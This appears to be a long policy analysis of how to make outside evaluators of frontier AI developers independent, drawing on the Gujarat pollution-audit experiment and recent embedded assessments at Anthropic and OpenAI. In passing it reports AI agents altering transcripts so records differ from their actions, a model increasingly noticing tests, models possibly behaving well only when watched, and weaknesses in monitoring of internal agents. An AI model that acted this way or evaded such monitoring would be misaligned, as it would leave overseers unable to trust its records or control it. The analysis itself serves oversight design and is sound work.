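In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, sample the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

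The safeguards did not work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that reported what they paid spent 24,000 rupees on average, but proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator expected inaccurate reports and gave them only a cursory review.

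The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary system | Tested system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
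| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at plants in the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants were above the limit for particles in chimney gases, while the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where an invented figure would attract little attention.

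Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the tested group than in the ordinary group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped.

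The worst polluters made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because honest reports put mainly the worst polluters at risk of serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

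Every plant in the tested group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would work alone. A central fund achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and without checks an auditor can take a higher fee without improving the audit. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, because reported pollution in the tested group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when this began. But that was a comparison over time, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the rise.

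The parts reinforce each other because they affect different terms of the same calculation. Suppose that future work from a client is worth V to an auditor, and that an honest but damaging report raises the chance of losing this work by q. If the auditor softens the report instead, there is a chance b that someone will discover it, at a cost L to the auditor. An auditor who cares only about money will soften the report when

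qV > bL

Random assignment brings q close to zero. Repeat checks raise b, and a generous fee raises L because a disgraced auditor has more income to lose. Suppose an AI evaluator has $5 million of future work at stake, a candid report would raise the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, and a softened report has a one-in-five chance of being discovered. Softening the report is then worth $1.5 million, so discovery would have to cost the evaluator more than $7.5 million to deter it.

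### What carries over to AI

There are few frontier developers, so an evaluator that offends one loses a large part of its potential work. This makes the conflict of interest at least as serious as in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market also have more reason to protect their reputations, but based on American experience, they doubt that reputation is enough without oversight.

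Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI developers than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer in depth. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where such learning is expensive. An independent body could choose evaluators for several years at a time, which would remove the developer's influence over the choice even if it was not random.

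A second evaluator could check some of the first one's work by rereading a sample of the same records, or by rerunning one in five of the model tests if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. Judgements about whether managers took a warning seriously are much harder to repeat. Paying for accuracy on those judgements would be risky, because it would reward the first evaluator for agreeing with a second opinion that might be wrong.

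The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI, because it depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Better incentives for AI monitors should make their reports more honest, but developers may not act on those reports unless bad findings have serious consequences for them.

### Who could pay

Having the developer pay is the easiest arrangement to set up. It needs no new law, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost. It also reproduces the ordinary system in Gujarat. Legislation requiring audits may not change who hires the auditor. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the law as requiring each developer to "annually retain a third party". On that wording, the developer will still hire its own auditor.

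A large firm such as Accenture depends less on one client than a small evaluator does. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion in its joint effort with Accenture over five years. Even if all of that went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But a harsh report could also damage other business between the two, which could matter more than the evaluation fee. In December 2025 the companies announced a joint group to sell services built on Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them.

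The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict as auditor of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. It was also earning millions in consulting fees from Enron, and it overlooked signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, but the partners who handled the account had far more at stake than the firm as a whole. A monitoring body should therefore ask how much the people who write the report and their employer each stand to lose.

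For-profit evaluators can raise capital and offer competitive salaries, which helps them expand quickly. But they also need customers, and their investors may have interests of their own. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside evaluators, is a for-profit company in which Anthropic invested in 2025. That stake could bias Goodfire against OpenAI, so a monitor needs to disclose its ties to a developer's competitors as well as to the developer itself.

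Monitors funded by philanthropy do not need payment from developers. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding programme run by the conference organisation TED. It refused payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face hack. But Koivula and Tlaie argue that donations are unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry of assessors. Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large investment round, and a ban on money from developers and their executives would not cover a shareholder like him.

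Refusing payment also does not free an evaluator from the developer's control. OpenAI could still limit what METR examined in the Hugging Face inquiry, and the investigators could not query the model involved. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the developer sets the terms whether it hires an evaluator or only agrees to give one access.

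Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the same weakness. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, the nonprofit and its staff will take no payment for six weeks of work inside the company, starting in early December. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide equipment and desks. The two intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's consent for the second assessment. In the calculation above, V is then the value of future access instead of future fees.

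An industry levy could provide more money without letting each developer choose its own assessor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for the leading companies at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. This comes closest to the system tested in Gujarat. However, the researchers there raised the pool's money themselves, so their results do not show how well a levy on the plants would have worked.

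The proposal's main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. A company could stop paying after a bad report, and the others might then question whether to continue. Meta's trust for its Oversight Board has the same weakness. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by developers, to start the fund, which would give those companies influence over its first rules. A levy would be safer if contributions were due several years in advance or if a law made them compulsory.

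Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate reports, since they pay when they underestimate a risk. In 1865 a boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person, and more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the inspection organisations known as TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to AI developers that submit to credible assessments.

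Boiler explosions were local and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. A disaster caused by AI could affect many customers at once and cost more than any policy would cover, so insurers have no financial stake in harm beyond the policy limit, but the public does. Insurers also have no reason to check promises that do not affect the claims they pay, or to publish what they learn. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that developers will have little need for insurance unless the law makes them liable for the harm they cause.

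The state can compel every developer to pay, including those that would never volunteer. It can do this without general taxation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates. But a government that wants its companies to win a race in AI may not want a monitor that slows them down, and legislators can cut a monitor's budget after an unwelcome report. States such as California plan to register AI auditors, but registration does not determine who hires them.

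A compulsory levy paid into an independent fund seems the best of these options, because no single developer could reduce the monitors' income or pick their successors. It would need legislation and would probably take years to set up. Until then, multi-year philanthropic grants are preferable to fees from developers. If a developer pays directly, it should commit the full amount for a fixed period before the work starts, so it cannot save money by ending the contract after a bad finding.

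### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The researchers' public letter of 18 September gives evaluators something to ask for in negotiations with developers. Its full text, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), contains five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the developer, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
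2. Each developer should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and have direct contact with the developer's board.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators, and evaluators should have funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the developer's own senior risk assessors, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

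The first condition includes a ban on payment that depends on findings, but the ban alone would not have solved the problem in Gujarat. Auditors had a reason to report favourably even if their contracts did not reward it, because they knew the plant would choose next year's auditor. The fourth condition is therefore at least as important as the first, but the letter does not specify who should provide the continuing funds.

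The second condition could help to replace the repeat checks used in Gujarat. If two evaluators examine some of the same safeguards, an unusually generous verdict from one will stand out. But OpenAI could give each of four evaluators a separate subject, and readers would then be unable to compare their results.

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as an example of how such terms could become formal rules. It lists work by METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adoption. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. This disclosure lets readers judge how free an evaluator was, but it does not require a developer to offer better terms. Transluce has said that its access will not be comparable to an employee's, so the pilot will not meet the letter's fifth condition.

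Several signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations and would benefit if every developer had to admit several evaluators. But their demands for independence would also restrict their own business, which makes those demands more credible. The letter acknowledges that its list is not comprehensive, and it omits much that a standing board would need, including fixed terms, protection from dismissal, rules on employees' shareholdings and waiting periods between jobs.

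### Appointment, terms and dismissal

A developer that cannot choose its monitors may still influence them if it can choose their replacements. The safest arrangement is for a panel without an industry majority to appoint a board's members. Developers could object to a candidate on stated grounds, such as a security risk, but the panel would decide. The panel should publish its members' names and its reasons for each appointment, which would avoid the uncertainty about who appoints the polio programme's board.

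Members should serve a single fixed term. A member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please the appointing body, just as an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client. If nine members serve six-year terms and three seats fall vacant every two years, anyone who gained control of the appointing panel would need at least two years to replace a majority. Single terms waste experience, so they should be long enough for members to use what they learn.

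Dismissal only for cause means the board's founding rules list the grounds for removing a member, such as a serious security breach, an undisclosed conflict of interest or inability to do the job. The grounds must not include an unpopular finding. Someone other than the monitored developer should decide whether any of these grounds apply and publish the decision.

American law can weaken this protection against removal for a board that Congress creates. In 2002 Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors and allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to remove its members only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010 because the commissioners were also protected from removal by the president. In 2021 the Commission dismissed the board's chairman and announced that it would seek candidates for all five seats. A private board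 established by contract would not face the same constitutional problem, but its members would be protected only as long as the contract lasted.

A developer can in effect dismiss an evaluator by ending its contract or declining to renew it. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, under terms on access, independence and legal protection that both sides agree in advance. A three-year agreement that the developer could end only for listed reasons would be a good starting point. Six-week and four-month assessments may be sensible trials, but they give the developer frequent opportunities not to renew.

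Long agreements can also bring evaluators too close to the staff they assess. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge, a desk and invitations to staff drinks, and then find it difficult to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotation, a common remedy in which evaluators are regularly replaced. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but it did little good because plants also chose each new auditor. Rotation is useful only when someone independent picks the successor. Replacing some of an evaluator's team each year would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole organisation.

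OpenAI must also review and approve the staff whom Transluce sends, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because embedded staff will see valuable secrets and a competitor might try to place someone among them. But a developer could use the same power to reject a well-known critic, and an evaluator might avoid proposing one. An independent vetting body could do the security checks instead. Failing that, the developer should give written reasons for each rejection, and the evaluator should publish the number of rejections. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declines, and it could do the same for staff.

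### Shares, former employers and future jobs

AI developers often pay their staff partly in shares. Former employees may be unable to sell these for some time, as Koivula and Tlaie observe, so an evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own part of it. An evaluator with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if their report lowered the share price by 5%. An evaluator with shares in a competitor could gain from a damaging report.

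A monitoring body can require its members and senior staff to disclose any holdings in AI developers and sell them where possible. A blind trust, in which a manager invests someone's money without telling the owner where it is, does not help if it contains only shares that nobody can sell, because the owner knows what is in it. People who cannot sell their holdings in a developer should not work on monitoring it or its close competitors. These rules should also cover stock options, promised bonuses and spouses' holdings, which create the same incentive.

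Future jobs with a developer are harder to control because a monitor's staff may not yet know that they want one. A cooling-off period bars people from moving directly between a developer and its monitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest such periods to protect developers' intellectual property, but the periods also protect independence, since an evaluator who cannot join the company next year has less reason to impress it now. The strictest version is the World Bank Group's lifetime ban on employing former heads of its ombudsman.

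A lifetime ban would be excessive for a young engineer who spends a year testing models, and it would discourage people from becoming evaluators because the field has only a few other employers. A reasonable rule would be two years for board members and anyone who signs a report, and six months to a year for technical staff, with pay during the ban if it leaves them without work. These lengths are a judgement, and no experiment like Gujarat's supports a particular one.

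### Finding experts without ties

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave a monitor with nobody who understands the systems it is checking. The best way to learn how a frontier model is trained is to work for a company that trains one, and developers pay far more than most nonprofits. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not have. A long waiting period before a developer's former staff can join a monitor also makes their expertise less useful, because the field changes within months.

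The objection is strong enough to rule out banning monitors from hiring anyone who has worked for a developer. In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported more honestly when the payment and checking arrangements changed. This suggests that a monitor can employ people with industry experience if it removes their financial reasons to be lenient. But the experiment did not test the effects of loyalty to former colleagues or a shared belief that the company is doing important work, and changing who pays will not remove either.

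A monitor can deal with its staff's ties to a developer by dividing the work. Former employees of the developer could explain its systems, design tests and identify misleading answers, while people without ties to the company decide what the evidence shows and sign the report. Those who sign would need enough technical knowledge to challenge the monitor's own experts. Former employees of other developers could help them do so, provided the monitor watches for hostility towards a competitor as well as for leniency.

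People who have never trained a frontier model can do much of the work. Cybersecurity specialists can inspect access controls, and experienced investigators can compare dates, read decision records and interview staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend using several evaluation organisations where one lacks the necessary range of skills. Scarce experts could then concentrate on questions only they can answer, such as whether a training method might have taught a model to hide its behaviour.

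A monitoring body should publish each exception it makes to its conflict-of-interest rules, with the person's ties, their role and the reason nobody else could do the job. If most of the people signing its reports need an exception, the body is not yet independent, even if they are all honest. It could spend part of its budget training specialists from universities and other industries, so that it needs fewer exceptions each year.

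## Deciding what monitors may see and whom they may question

Expert monitors are of little use if they see only what a developer has prepared for them. An access agreement has to settle which evidence they can obtain, how long they stay, whom they can question and who decides on their requests for more. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried several arrangements since March 2026. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, set out the options in a September 2026 paper.

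### What each kind of access can establish

Suppose a developer has promised to monitor the AI agents it uses internally and to have a person review every serious alert. A monitor could check whether the developer has kept this promise by examining documents, activity records, live systems and the models, and by talking to staff.

Documents such as policies, incident reports and minutes show what the company decided and when its managers learned of a problem. They are the best evidence for checking promises about decisions, such as whether a manager approved a release before a promised test was complete. They are weaker evidence that a safeguard works, because the people who built the safeguard often wrote the documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied largely on documents. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report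 arguing that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR could examine the reasoning, but a reviewer of drafts has to trust that the developer left out nothing important.

Logs and transcripts record what happened on particular days, so a monitor can use them to check whether alerts reached a person and how long that took. They can also reveal exceptions that a summary figure leaves out. OpenAI had reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic, but Charnock and colleagues point out that its monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

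Records may be incomplete or false. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated that attack and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the record differ from what they had done. A monitor therefore needs some evidence the agents had no way to alter.

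A monitor with access to live systems can send test cases through the alert system and see whether anyone responds. METR did this kind of testing at Anthropic in March 2026 and found weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents. METR described one weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so a document review would probably have missed it. Testing a copy of the system is less reliable because developers constantly change the original, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the copy still matches it.

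Live tests can also trigger false alarms and disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tag evaluators' activity so that staff can filter out the resulting alerts. A monitor should agree to this only if the people whose response it is testing cannot see the tags.

Testing a model shows what it can do and how it tends to behave. Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the final version, shortly before release. A model may behave well only when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company before release, and that many risks depend on the procedures around the model.

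Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can help show whether it has learned to recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model, whose written reasoning mentioned being tested in 2% of cases at the start of one stage of training and in more than 20% later. Such remarks could disappear before release, either because the model no longer notices tests or because it no longer writes down that it has noticed. Someone with only the finished model would then not know that the remarks had ever appeared.

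Employees know about unwritten habits, such as ignoring one type of alert because it is usually wrong. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". But staff can misremember, exaggerate or keep quiet to protect themselves. A monitor should use what they say to decide which records to request, and look for confirmation before publishing it as a finding.

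Written questions take less effort than consulting staff in person. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The questionnaire let METR compare the four companies on the same subjects. It also gave each company time to polish its answers, which an employee talking to an evaluator in the same office would not have.

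A monitor with only one kind of access can easily reach the wrong conclusion. For example, the policy might require a person to review every alert, and the logs might show that someone closed them all within an hour. It might take a conversation with the reviewer, or a test alert that should have caused alarm, to reveal that the reviewer was closing alerts without reading them.

### The standard of equal access

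No agreement can list in advance every file that monitors will need. Charnock and colleagues instead propose giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar work. Depending on the subject, these would be the developer's risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers. The developer should also give evaluators anything else they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason.

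This standard is practical because the developer has already decided what information those employees need and how to protect it. It also makes refusals easier to judge, because a developer that lets its own risk assessors open a file has to explain why an evaluator with the same training and obligations cannot.

An agreement that grants "employee-like" access must say which job it means, since the phrase could describe the access of a senior researcher or a new recruit in marketing. Even a senior job may be the wrong comparison. If a company excludes its risk assessors from release decisions, evaluators with the same access will be excluded too. Monitors who check commitments should therefore ask for the same access as the executive responsible for the safety framework, including papers sent to the board.

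Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and model alignment. All three matter to the risks of a company's own use of AI and are hard to examine from outside. They leave the protection of model weights, and compliance with any future agreement to slow development, for later assessments. This order makes sense for evaluators studying risk, but a body that monitors commitments would need to include release decisions from the start. Otherwise it could examine all three subjects and still miss a broken promise to test a model before release.

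**How long monitors stay**

A fixed period is easy to plan, but the developer and the evaluators have to choose it before the evaluators understand the systems. METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was supposed to take two days on site but took six. A flexible assessment continues until the evaluators have answered an agreed set of questions, which gives them time to follow up on surprises. However, the two sides may disagree about when the questions have been answered.

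Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to be present continuously because findings soon become outdated. Evaluators who stay can also check whether the developer has fixed the faults they found. Colleagues who do not work at the developer could periodically review their findings, to reduce the risk that the evaluators become too close to the people around them. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, the paper recommends regular visits of flexible length, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

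**When they visit**

A developer that decides when each assessment takes place can invite evaluators when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule removes this choice but gives staff time to tidy up before each assessment. Assessments after particular events, such as a large increase in a model's capabilities, focus on the riskiest periods. However, outsiders usually depend on the developer to tell them that such an event has happened.

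Unannounced visits give the best view of ordinary working conditions. International nuclear inspectors and British food hygiene officers already make them. Charnock and colleagues warn that such visits would be difficult and costly at an AI developer, which might have to vet visitors, prepare equipment and make staff available at short notice.

Most of these drawbacks disappear if vetted evaluators with company laptops already work in the building. They could ask at nine in the morning for the previous night's alerts, before anyone had time to prepare. Short notice is most useful for checking things that people can quickly rearrange, such as who is reviewing alerts, and adds little when checking a training run that ended months ago. A monitoring body could therefore ask for a continuous presence and the right to request current records without notice, which would leave little need for surprise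 visits.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

Charnock and colleagues regard METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the company's monitoring of its own agents. METR (2026) reported finding several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage risk. An outsider was thus able to find real faults in a few weeks, but the pilot covered only a small part of what the company does.

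The inquiry at OpenAI followed in July and August. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher did the work, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on a message board that the agents had used. Reading the board at ten seconds an entry would take one person about 417 eight-hour days, while the three investigators had a combined 18 days on site.

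The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A huge archive is useful to monitors only if they have the time and computing power to search it. They should also read a random sample themselves to check what their software has missed.

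METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between 21 July and 11 August, but announced the review only in October. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. This is a common weakness of short visits, because companies usually make repairs after the evaluators have left.

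METR's current work at Anthropic is much broader. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

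Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. The exclusion of privileged information could become a problem because a company can copy its lawyers into a sensitive discussion and then claim privilege. Courts often deal with this by requiring a list of withheld documents with their dates, authors and general subjects, and monitors could ask for the same.

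Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio has the lowest and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its other partnerships are at an early stage, with more limited access. One of these partners is Accenture, which has a billion-dollar partnership with Anthropic but currently sees less than METR, a nonprofit that takes no money from developers.

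OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes four agreements. Apollo Research's is the largest of those that state a team size and length. If all six of its evaluators work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI, more than 30 times as many as METR's March pilot took.

| Arrangement | People and time | What they can examine | Staff and further access |
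|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the live monitoring of internal agents | A single engagement; the two sides planned a follow-up only tentatively |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face inquiry | Three people, six days on site | Transcripts and message-board entries | Evaluators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data; OpenAI agreed to two extra visits |
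| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring review | Two people, three weeks | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff; OpenAI had the evaluators accompanied on site |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, continuing | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams see them | Anthropic encourages staff to share information; it has set three exclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI selects the staff, though Apollo can suggest names; OpenAI can withhold information on listed grounds |
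| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | First, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the run and access that OpenAI has agreed to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety cases | OpenAI decides each request for more access |
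| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | The team works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, trains a model by rewarding some results and not others. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than a monitor's. OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's researchers may make OpenAI's models safer, but they should not count as outsiders checking whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

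Even the largest of these teams is small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects that a team trying to read everything an employee can and also design its own tests would spend most of its time keeping up. Krell's industry sells security assessments, so he has some interest in calling for larger ones, but his point about volume fits what happened in the Hugging Face inquiry. A small team with broad access should choose a few commitments to examine each quarter and publish a list of those it did not examine.

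### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the November agreements provide less. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Apollo's terms are the clearest example of these limits. OpenAI has agreed to provide code, datasets, training results and the ability to query models at intermediate stages, but only for agreed claims and particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable,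 but Apollo will find it hard to know why a file is missing.

METR also wanted more access than it got. In October it proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. As Mother Jones pointed out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that its assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but the footnote supports its criticism.

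In reply, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors would get access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, including those most important for "timely safety claims". The company also says that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally.

OpenAI's other defence, the lack of standards for embedded evaluation, is a poor explanation for the narrow terms, because Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier without waiting for standards. Ahmad's argument about depth is better, since someone who wants to know whether training taught a model to undermine its controls may learn more from checkpoints and reward records than from a desk and a Slack account. OpenAI's terms suit that kind of research but are much less suitable for checking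 whether the company keeps its commitments, because a monitor must be able to look where the company has not suggested looking.

For example, one of the four claims that Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which means secretly working against the company's attempts to align or control them. A single attempt would disprove the claim. If OpenAI has chosen which models and periods Apollo can examine, Apollo could report that it found no attempt in the material it saw. It could not verify the claim, because an attempt might have occurred in the models or periods it did not examine.

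Apollo has since acknowledged the problem. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them. Researchers at Nightingale had the same concern. Apollo can speak openly about this because its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. The right makes it harder to present a narrow assessment as a thorough one, though it gives Apollo no additional evidence.

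OpenAI could keep most of its records confidential and still let Apollo choose what to examine, for example by letting it pick 20 of the past year's internal deployments at random for full examination. Apollo could then draw a conclusion about the whole year, and could report any refusal by OpenAI to hand over records for one of the 20.

### Protecting employees who speak

Interview rules affect employees as much as evaluators. According to Boise State Public Radio, if someone not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted engineer who believes that managers have ignored a warning would therefore be unable to explain it to Apollo until OpenAI was involved.

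Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is defensible because an employee may be wrong and a company should be able to correct errors. But asking OpenAI to confirm a statement can reveal who made it, especially if only a few approved employees know the subject. Apollo should look for independent evidence first and ask for confirmation only when it can't find any.

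Reuters reports that METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Even when an interview is held in private, the company can often find out who attended from calendars and door records. The monitor should choose the interviewees itself from a full list of staff, and should interview enough of them that a critical remark could have come from many people. For example, if one member of a team of 12 is unhappy, giving all 12 the same interview would make the source of a criticism much less obvious than interviewing that person alone.

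Existing protections leave a gap for employees who talk to evaluators. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, developers should not retaliate against evaluators, but this does not protect the employees who speak to them. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing serious risks when they report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but not when they report them to an evaluator working under contract. An employee might therefore be safer reporting a danger to the attorney general than to an evaluator the company invited in to look for it.

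An access agreement can close much of this gap. The developer should promise not to punish anyone for giving honest information to the monitor, and should tell all staff so in writing. It should also waive any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from speaking. Charnock and colleagues recommend that agreements preserve people's legal rights to report wrongdoing, which matters if the monitor fails to act.

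Retaliation is difficult to prove because a company can usually give another reason for dismissing someone. The agreement could require the developer to tell the monitor whenever it dismisses, demotes or reassigns anyone the monitor interviewed in the previous year. The monitor could then examine the developer's reasons and check how it treated similar employees. It could report a pattern without having to decide whether any dismissal was lawful. Nobody has tested such a rule at an AI developer, and it would do little for employees the developer never lets the monitor meet.

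The rule should also let developers punish real misconduct. An employee who sends model weights to a friend should not escape dismissal by calling the friend an evaluator. A clear list of approved monitors, along with secure ways to contact them, would protect honest employees and make this excuse implausible.

### Trade secrets, security and staff time

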